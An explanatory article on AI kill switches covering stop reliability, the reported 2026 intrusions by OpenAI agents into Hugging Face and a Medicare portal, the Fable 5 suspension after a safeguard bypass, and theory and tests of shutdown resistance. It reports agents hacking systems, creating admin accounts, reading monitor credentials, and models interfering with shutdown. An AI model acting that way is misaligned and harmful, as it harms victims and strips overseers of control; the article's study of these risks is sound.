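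ISO also wants to spare the person at a machine's red button from having to look for the least disruptive stop during an emergency. A company can get closer to the machine standard by deciding beforehand which stop to use when, and writing it down. For example, the engineer on duty might first revoke an agent's login, then take the whole service offline if the activity continues after two minutes. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" with a kill switch.

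### Authorisation that expires

All of these stops require a person to act or a trigger to go off. The alternative is a system that stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run.

A worker who programs an industrial robot from inside its working area holds an enabling device, usually a three-position switch. OSHA explains that the robot can move only while the worker keeps the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops it, so the robot stops if a frightened worker drops the device or clenches it, or if the worker faints.

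Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested to Hall that every chip in a data centre could be built to stop unless it received a message each minute. Sherlock recommends credentials that expire after a set time, a more modest measure that cloud services already offer. An agent with a one-hour login loses its access within the hour unless a person or program issues a new one.

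If the connection between a control room and a data centre breaks, a system that needs a signal to stop will keep running, while one that needs a signal to keep running will stop. Stopping is better if it is safe, as with the saw. But if users depend on the system every minute, a lost signal could itself cause an emergency.

Lost messages would also be common in a large data centre. If one message in 100,000 goes missing, a chip that needs one every minute stops about five times a year. Among 10,000 such chips, one stops every ten minutes on average. The operators could let each chip miss two messages in a row and stop only at the third, which would almost eliminate these false stops if the losses are independent of one another. An intended stop would then take up to three minutes instead of one.

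The renewal interval limits how long a system can continue after renewals stop. If renewals stop at a random moment, an agent with a one-hour login keeps its access for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at most. That is too long to prevent a deletion that takes seconds, so short-lived credentials are mainly useful for agents that someone has forgotten or can no longer reach.

Expiry does not remove the need to detect a problem either. If a program renews every login without checking anything, a misbehaving agent keeps its access until somebody intervenes, just as it would with an ordinary switch. Renewal has to depend on a person's judgment or on a test that the agent can fail.

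### How often the stop itself fails

Engineers measure a safety device's reliability by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work at the moment it is needed. An emergency stop may sit idle for years, and a broken one looks the same as a working one until someone tests it or needs it. For a single device, the average probability is approximately

(dangerous failure rate × test interval) / 2

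The dangerous failure rate counts only faults that would prevent the device from working and that nobody notices between tests. The division by 2 is needed because a fault can occur at any time between two tests, so on average it occurs halfway through and remains undiscovered for the other half.

Suppose a switch has 0.1 such failures a year, or one every ten years on average. With yearly tests, its probability of failure on demand is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5 percent. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4 percent. The switch breaks just as often in both cases, but with monthly tests it spends much less time broken.

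The formula assumes that failures are rare and equally likely at any time, that every test finds every fault, and that repairs take no time. The assumption about tests matters a lot. Suppose the monthly test misses one type of fault, which accounts for a tenth of all failures, and nobody examines the switch more thoroughly during its ten years of use. The faults that the test can find contribute about 0.4 percentage points. The others occur at a rate of 0.01 a year and stay hidden for five years on average, so they contribute 0.01 × 10 / 2, or 5 points. The total is about 5.4 percent, slightly worse than a perfect annual test would give. Testing every week would lower it only to about 5.1 percent.

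A test of the switch also covers only the action step. A company can press the button every month and still not know whether its staff would notice an incident at night, or whether the person on duty would be willing to stop a profitable service. Testing those things requires unannounced drills, which companies run less often because they are expensive and annoying. Adding a second switch makes a failed stop less likely, but if one fault can disable both switches, the chance that both fail is higher than the product of their separate failure probabilities.

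The formula suits hardware because springs and relays wear out at unpredictable moments, and engineers can estimate how often from thousands of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, but a change can break it. After Knight moved Power Peg's own stopping mechanism, the function that counted completed trades, in 2005, it would have failed every time anyone used the code, and it stayed that way for seven years. Only a test run after the move could have revealed the fault. It therefore makes more sense to test software after every change than on a fixed schedule. OSHA notes that employers can compare the checksums of a robot's safety settings, short codes calculated from the settings, to see quickly whether anything has changed since the last inspection. The same check works for software, though it shows only that something changed, not whether the stop still works.

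A company can also test a software stop many times, much as an auditor runs random inputs through a hiring tool. If the stop works in all 300 trials, its failure rate is probably below 1 percent. That estimate holds only if the trials resemble real emergencies, with overloaded servers and many processes running at once, and a software update can invalidate it.

Even a realistic shutdown test may not show how an AI agent would respond in an emergency. A relay cannot distinguish a test from an emergency, but an agent may behave differently in the two, and it may have acquired new tools or started other processes since the last test. Three hundred successful shutdowns of an agent doing routine office work are therefore weak evidence that a shutdown would work while the agent is breaking into another company's servers.

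## Where a stop does not reach, and what stopping costs

Even a stop that works perfectly may affect only the copies of a model that its owner controls. The number of copies outside that control depends mainly on how the developer distributes the model.

### Who can still stop what

A model is simplest to stop when only its developer serves it, because the developer can refuse all requests and no customer has a copy. Even then, the developer may lose track of copies inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards shut down the research model mainly responsible, which only a small number of its staff had used. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff believed they had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but they later found one more saved version and shut it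 down on July 29.

Many developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies. To stop a model everywhere, the developer then has to cut off access on every cloud, either through a control it has kept or by asking the cloud company to act. Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 from all customers on June 12, after an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access through its own products would resume on July 1, but gave no date for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

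A model can also be embedded in other software, such as an accounting program that uses it to read invoices. The model's developer can cut off the software vendor, which stops the feature for all of the vendor's customers. The vendor can turn off the feature or switch to another model. A firm that uses the program may only be able to stop using it or block its network traffic. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava explains that such firms can't intervene in the vendor's system, and that larger companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on an AI function. Some now ask for a contractual right to stop these functions. That helps, but the firm still depends on the vendor to respond at any hour.

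The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can't turn off copies that people have already downloaded. It can remove the download page, but anyone with a copy can still share it. Whoever runs a copy can stop it. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who misuses a copy on its servers, and a victim can block the traffic, but nobody can verify that all copies have stopped.

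The same independence can help defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards, which couldn't tell investigators from attackers, blocked their requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### What remains after a stop

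Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. If it has emailed the wrong price to 2,000 customers, the company can send a correction, but some customers may already have placed orders. If it has copied passwords, their owners can change them and make the copies useless, but patients whose diagnoses it has copied have no such remedy. Code that the agent has installed may keep running after the agent stops, so somebody has to find and remove it.

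During the intrusion into Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution, but these steps did not retrieve the copied code.

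The agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where staff later removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. On July 19, agents running a different model regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind. Stopping only the first model would not have prevented this.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack.

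The dates in the table come from OpenAI's report, except for the July 12 entry, which comes from METR, and the date Hugging Face cut off access, which comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Early warning | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff advise that the evaluation run need not stop. |
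| July 5–7 | Second warning | Staff find that someone has gained administrator access to an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. The evaluations resume on July 7. |
| July 8 | Start | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11 | Intrusion | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 12 | Decline | Many agents' runs end, for reasons METR does not know. |
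| July 13 | Containment by the victim | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| July 16 | Disclosure | Hugging Face reports an attack by AI agents, without knowing whose they are. |
| July 19 | Discovery | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
| July 20 | Attribution and first containment | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation. |
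| July 25 | Wider stop | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |
| July 29 | Last known copy | OpenAI shuts down the version it had missed. |

OpenAI discovered almost by accident that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. It made the connection three days later, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

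METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the attack, so the dates for those stages come mainly from OpenAI. Those dates are probably reliable, since a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing delay. Anonymous sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* also say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. The July dates support him. OpenAI took 11 days to discover the problem and about one more day to begin containing it. By then Hugging Face had kept the agents out for a week, so OpenAI's stop did nothing to limit the intrusion there.

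Detection caused the longest delay, but the decisions to continue did at least as much damage. On June 27 the monitoring tool worked, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation but let it continue. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack, which came from later runs, but suspending all such evaluations until somebody understood the agents' behavior would have. OpenAI had a second chance on July 5, with stronger evidence, and resumed testing two days later. It now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Action and verification were also slow. OpenAI needed nine days after the first containment to find the last copy.

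### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, up to 54 days later. It notified the government on September 10, at least 29 days after recording the incident and 83 days after the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days, counting from June 18, the US date.

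The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent did obtain aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

A better kill switch would not have helped, because nobody knew about the breach at the time. OpenAI found it later, in a review of past runs begun after the Hugging Face attack. The government's systems had also missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

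OpenAI sent its email 29 days after it recorded the incident, so slow detection doesn't explain the delay. During that time the portal's weakness remained open to anyone else who found it, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, couldn't fix a problem it didn't know about. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. A plan for stopping an agent therefore also needs the names of people to call at the organisations it may have affected.

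### Who stopped what in 2026

Fable 5 was stopped much faster, and on much weaker evidence of harm. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, three days after the launch. The government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government gave approval on June 26, but Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days.

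The government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to Anthropic, the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. For one vulnerability, it also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the suspension kept little from attackers, who could have used the other models. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share.

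The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers still face some disruption.

In July, OpenAI itself decided to stop, based on its internal investigation and what it learned from Hugging Face. It first interrupted the hacking evaluations, and on July 25 it interrupted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. OpenAI had never intended to release the model, so customers lost little or nothing.

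### Fallbacks and the decision to stop

A stop is more disruptive when people depend on the system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Suppose a hospital issues 600 scan reports a day with a model's help and can issue only 400 without it. An outage as long as Fable 5's would leave a backlog of 3,800 reports. If the hospital could then clear 50 more reports a day than came in, it would need another 76 days to catch up. It would also have to decide which patients could safely wait.

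The fallback can be an older model, a model from another provider, or staff who do the work by hand. Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models in June, but that wouldn't have helped if the order had covered the whole company. Models from two providers can fail together if both run in the same data centre. A fallback also needs testing before anyone relies on it.

A good fallback also makes it easier to decide to stop. Suppose stopping costs C, and would prevent harm of H if the system really is malfunctioning. If the operator thinks this has probability p, stopping is worthwhile on average when

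p × H > C, or p > C/H

If stopping costs $2 million and a malfunction could cause $10 million in harm, the operator should stop once the probability of a malfunction exceeds 20 percent. If a fallback reduces the cost of stopping to $200,000, the threshold falls to 2 percent. An operator who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a malfunction should therefore stop only if the fallback is available.

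A company may hesitate longer than this because other people bear part of the harm. If the company itself would pay only $4 million of the $10 million, its threshold without a fallback is 50 percent. Regulators or courts can lower that threshold by making the company liable for the rest.

### False triggers and misuse

Whether the Fable 5 order was a false alarm depends on how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic points out that no agreed standard exists, and has proposed scoring a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Such scores could make decisions more consistent, but a developer that helps write the scale has an interest in a high threshold.

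A government could also misuse the power to stop models, for instance to pressure a company or foreign users. The Fable 5 order shows how little explanation a government may give, though it doesn't prove such a motive. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objects that this order did not come from a transparent process based on technical facts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Such checks would let domestic users keep access in a similar case, but would also make it easier to cut off everyone else.

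An attacker who gains control of a kill switch can use it to shut down a hospital's or a bank's systems. Someone could also set off an automatic stop by imitating the behavior that triggers it. Systems that monitor and stop agents are therefore targets themselves. Axios reports that the agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Requiring two people to approve a stop reduces the risk of misuse but delays the stop. A company could let one person stop a single agent and require two people to stop an entire service.

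### Whether "switch" is the right word

Critics object that the term "kill switch" suggests one device with one owner that ends everything at once. Bhargava points out that companies can't simply shut down software that no longer runs on their premises. In July, the agents ran on OpenAI's systems, used accounts at other companies and acted inside Hugging Face, and no single organisation could stop all of that. The term can also make buyers overconfident. The security company CrowdStrike sells an "AI Kill Switch" that terminates an agent inside a customer's organisation, stops it restarting and cuts off its network access. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, promises that customers who deploy agents with such a switch "stay in control", but the tool can't stop a copy running outside that organisation.

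Partial stops can still help despite these objections. On July 13, a week before OpenAI acted, Hugging Face cut off the agents without knowing which model was behind them. It may not deserve all the credit, since many runs had ended the day before, but other agents were still active in its code repositories on July 13.

Slowing a system down can also limit damage while people work out what is happening, and Bhargava advises companies to plan for such graduated responses. According to the reconstruction quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over roughly four and a half days, an average of fewer than three a minute. At one action a minute, the agents would have completed a little over a third as many in the same time. The benefit would depend on which actions came first, because a single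 action can copy a password or delete a database.

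## Whether an AI system has reason to allow its own shutdown

Cutting the power or blocking network traffic stops an AI system whether or not it cooperates. But an agent that can run commands and use accounts may be able to reach the controls meant to stop it, and a software switch within its reach works only if the agent doesn't interfere with it. In July 2026, agents inside OpenAI's systems could read credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

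Theorists have long doubted that it would. An agent with a goal usually achieves less of it once it is off, whatever the goal is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct. A robot built only to deliver coffee has a reason to protect its switch because a stopped robot delivers none. (Saying that an agent "prefers" an outcome means here only that it picks the actions that lead to it.)

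*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes Turner and colleagues' well-known mathematical version of this argument. One objection is that knowing what agents would do under most possible goals reveals little about an agent with one particular goal. Another is that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat. Researchers have proposed several, but each has run into difficulties.

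### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a goal that would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the machine tries to maximize what a person values without knowing exactly what that is. It is considering one action and has three options: act immediately, which bypasses the person; switch itself off, which is worth zero; or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the switch.

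Suppose an agent wants to delete some files that look like duplicates. Deleting them has a 90 percent chance of being useful, worth +10, and a 10 percent chance of destroying something important, worth −20.

- Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Suppose an AI system is considering deletions, one in ten of which would lose 20 points. Deferring to a person who blocks only the harmful ones is worth 2 points more per deletion, on average, than acting without asking. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proves that deferring to a person who never misjudges an action is at least as good for the system as acting without asking or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

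Real people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer at rate e, she allows a good deletion with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 7, only if the person's error rate e is below 2/11, or about 18 percent. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 3.5, half as much as acting. The machine's reason to defer depends entirely on how good the person's judgment is, not on her authority.

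The advantage also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain that the action is good.

| Chance of harm | Acting | Deferring to a faultless person | Advantage of deferring | Deferring wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

In the last row, even a person who errs once in 200 decisions is too unreliable. The original paper assumed that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow one particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions as typically unrealistic and works out the machine's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of error.

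Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a machine that is confident and wrong can be dangerous if it doesn't defer. Suppose a harmless action is worth 10 and a harmful one −20. The true chance of harm is 10 percent, but the machine estimates it at 1 percent, and the person judges wrongly 5 percent of the time. Given its estimate, the machine will act without deferring if the person's error rate is above about 2 percent, so it acts. At the true chance of harm, acting is worth 7 on average, while deferring would have been worth 8.45.

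Designers can't ensure that a machine will allow its own shutdown by making it doubt everything. In the calculations in "The Off-Switch Game", more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the machine less useful to the person, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. "The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that its model treats the person's decision as the only source of information about her wishes. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

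Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already objected in *Corrigibility* (2015) that uncertainty doesn't give a system reason to allow shutdown if its designers gave it the wrong idea of what to be uncertain about. Their example is a system that aims to maximize people's "internal satisfaction" but doesn't know how best to produce it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

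### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows, but an agent that has just read 10,000 files usually knows things its supervisor doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that such private information can make it best for the machine to bypass the person, even if that person is perfectly rational.

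In their example, a person wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code written for one of the two versions, and that information is available only to the machine. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code for each combination, and not running it is worth zero.

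| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1.

The person and the machine do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other strategy does as well, so a machine that maximizes the shared payoff will run the code without asking her half the time.

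Under the best strategy, the machine may defer to a person less often when she has more information. Garber and colleagues show this in a variant with three versions of the operating system, comparing a person who sees only the first digit of the version number with one who sees all of it. Letting the machine send a short message beforehand can also make it defer less often. Always deferring is guaranteed to be among the best strategies if the person has all the information the machine has, or if the machine can send her all of it.

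In this example the bypass benefits the person, since she and the machine share a payoff. But Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out things people care about. An outside observer would also find it hard to tell a machine that bypasses the person for good reasons from one with a faulty goal.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions during training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, staff shut the robot down outside and carry it indoors to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time a trip takes, going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to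 stay inside, which the staff did not intend.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as though none will ever happen again. Such an agent has nothing to gain by avoiding interruptions or by seeking them. Whether an agent learns this depends on its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After every step they adjust the estimate toward a target:

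- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose an interruption forces the robot to stop once it is outside. With γ close to 1, Q-learning still values going outside at nearly 1, because carrying in the box remains the best next action. Sarsa includes the forced stops and values going outside at about 0.5. To correct this, the researchers changed one term in Sarsa so that, after an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

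The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations and an agent that tries every action in each one infinitely often. Interruptions that always succeed could prevent this, so during training the agent must sometimes ignore the button, which is an awkward property for an emergency stop. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring it is 1/√n after n visits to a situation, which is 10 percent after 100 visits and 1 percent after 10,000. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that the method works only if this chance falls slowly enough.

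The choice of learning method is a bigger obstacle. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly, are not safely interruptible in their standard form, although a simple change sometimes helps. Developers commonly use methods from this family to train language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can be made safely interruptible. But they proved a version of their result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great capability alone doesn't make resistance inevitable.

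### Making the agent indifferent

Designers could change an agent's goal, rather than how it learns, so that it gains nothing from blocking its shutdown button. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A capable AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, unless an explosion made no difference to its goal.

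Soares and colleagues examined this idea as part of their work on corrigibility, their term for an agent's willingness to let its makers correct it. They set five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent a press.
3. It doesn't try to cause one.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

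A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't meet these conditions. If the reward is lower than the value of continuing, the agent gains by preventing people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is higher, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing damage until its programmers step in. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case in which an agent receives negative rewards everywhere except in shutdown. The agent shuts itself down immediately, which is fairly safe but not very useful.

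Utility indifference adjusts the reward to remove the difference. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. The designers add 8 to the shutdown case. In general, the correction for an action a is

f(a) = E[normal value | no press, a] − E[shutdown value | press, a]

where E stands for the expected value. Both cases are now worth 10, so the agent won't pay anything to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because the correction is the same whatever it does next.

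This agent fails the fourth condition. Suppose it has to write software for construction machines. Software that obeys shutdown commands is worth 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does, as before. Software that ignores them is slightly quicker to write, so it is worth 10.1 if nobody presses the button, but −100 if somebody does, because the machines keep running. The correction adds 110.1 to that shutdown case, raising it to 10.1 as well, so the agent writes the software that ignores shutdown commands.

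The correction can also give an agent a reason to press its own shutdown button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button after tails, which leaves the button unpressed only after heads. The correction values both cases at what the agent expects when nobody presses, which is now 10. Building the arm is therefore worth more than watching, so the agent builds it.

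The researchers suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the problem with the arm. They consider the failure with the construction machines harder to fix, and they leave the shutdown problem unsolved.

### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different kind of agent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out his theorem about agents that can press their shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Such an agent prevents anyone from pressing the button if it expects to achieve more by continuing to run, and presses the button itself if it expects to achieve less.

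Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it prefers neither. It has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. For example, it prefers processing ten records in two hours to processing nine in the same time, but has no preference between either of these and processing three in one hour.

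Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between three records in one hour and ten records in two hours, any improvement to one option would break the tie, so it would prefer four records in one hour to ten in two. Thornley's agent prefers four records in one hour to three in one hour, but still has no preference between four in one hour and ten in two.

To handle uncertainty, the agent also needs a rule to compare the work done at each length while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose blocking the button takes enough effort that the agent completes one fewer record.

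| | Records if stopped after 1 hour | Records if it runs for 2 hours | Chance of running for 2 hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 3 | 10 | 50% | 6.5 |
| Blocks the button | 2 | 9 | 95% | 8.65 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of records blocks the shutdown button, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because blocking it would mean one record fewer whether the run is short or long. If blocking the button didn't reduce the number of records for either length of run, the rule would give Thornley's agent no reason against doing so.

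*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. With either approach, developers would have to train the preferences into the system. Ordinary training probably works against this, since an agent that stops early usually finishes less of its task and earns less reward.

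### What tests of language models show

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports tests in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Researchers disagree about why.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tries to explain models' risky behavior under threat by a personality-like tendency toward self-preservation. In a simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), models had to cross a lethal zone to complete a task. GPT-4o and three other models completed it only a third of the time, while larger ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always did. If models have a survival drive, it evidently doesn't always outweigh the task.

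Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation, that the instructions did not make clear which one had priority. When the researchers specified that shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in another 1,000 runs in which they told it a newer model would replace it. Each result suggests a failure rate below 0.3 percent, but only for that wording. Clarified instructions from another research group worked less well, and Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown even after an explicit instruction not to.

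Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that the models have a mild preference for self-preservation, and notes that they may have recognized the situation as a test. A commenter on the post objects that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the reasoning that theorists predicted. On this view, clear instructions outweigh that reasoning without removing it. The results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the explanation that the models were confused. If the commenter is right, clearer instructions may stop working when a model has more to gain from ignoring them.

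### What the proofs assume

The off-switch game assumes that the machine assigns sensible probabilities to what a person might want and treats her decision as evidence. Developers train language models on text, people's ratings and rewards for completed tasks. This training does not guarantee that a model will form such probabilities or act on them.

The game also has only one round, with no penalty for asking the person. An agent on a long task may face thousands of decisions, and each question takes up somebody's time. In the earlier example, with a 1 percent chance of harm, deferring gains only 0.2 points, so asking isn't worthwhile if the penalty for it is larger than that. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results hold only if there is no penalty for getting feedback.

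The result for Q-learning requires an agent that returns to every situation repeatedly, but a language model working on a long task rarely encounters exactly the same text twice. Utility indifference requires designers to write down the agent's goal and add a correction to it. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its behavior comes from billions of trained parameters. Soares and colleagues also assumed that designers could specify what counts as shutting down safely, and called that assumption unrealistic.

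Arguments that an AI system will resist shutdown depend on similar assumptions. Thornley's theorem, for example, applies to an agent whose preferences are consistent and that plans by working backward from its last decision to its first. Schlatter and colleagues found that models' behavior depended on whether the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, or in the user's message. A model that reacts this way probably doesn't act on one fixed set of preferences, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether it will resist shutdown.

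## Who may order a shutdown

So far, the company that runs an AI system has usually decided whether to shut it down. US lawmakers have proposed giving government officials this power as well, but Congress had passed none of their bills by the start of December 2026. The federal government has already forced a shutdown without such a law, by using export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, one of the most advanced kind.

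### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The clauses described here come from a print dated July 13.

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It puts duties on a company only if the company runs such a system or a product containing one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

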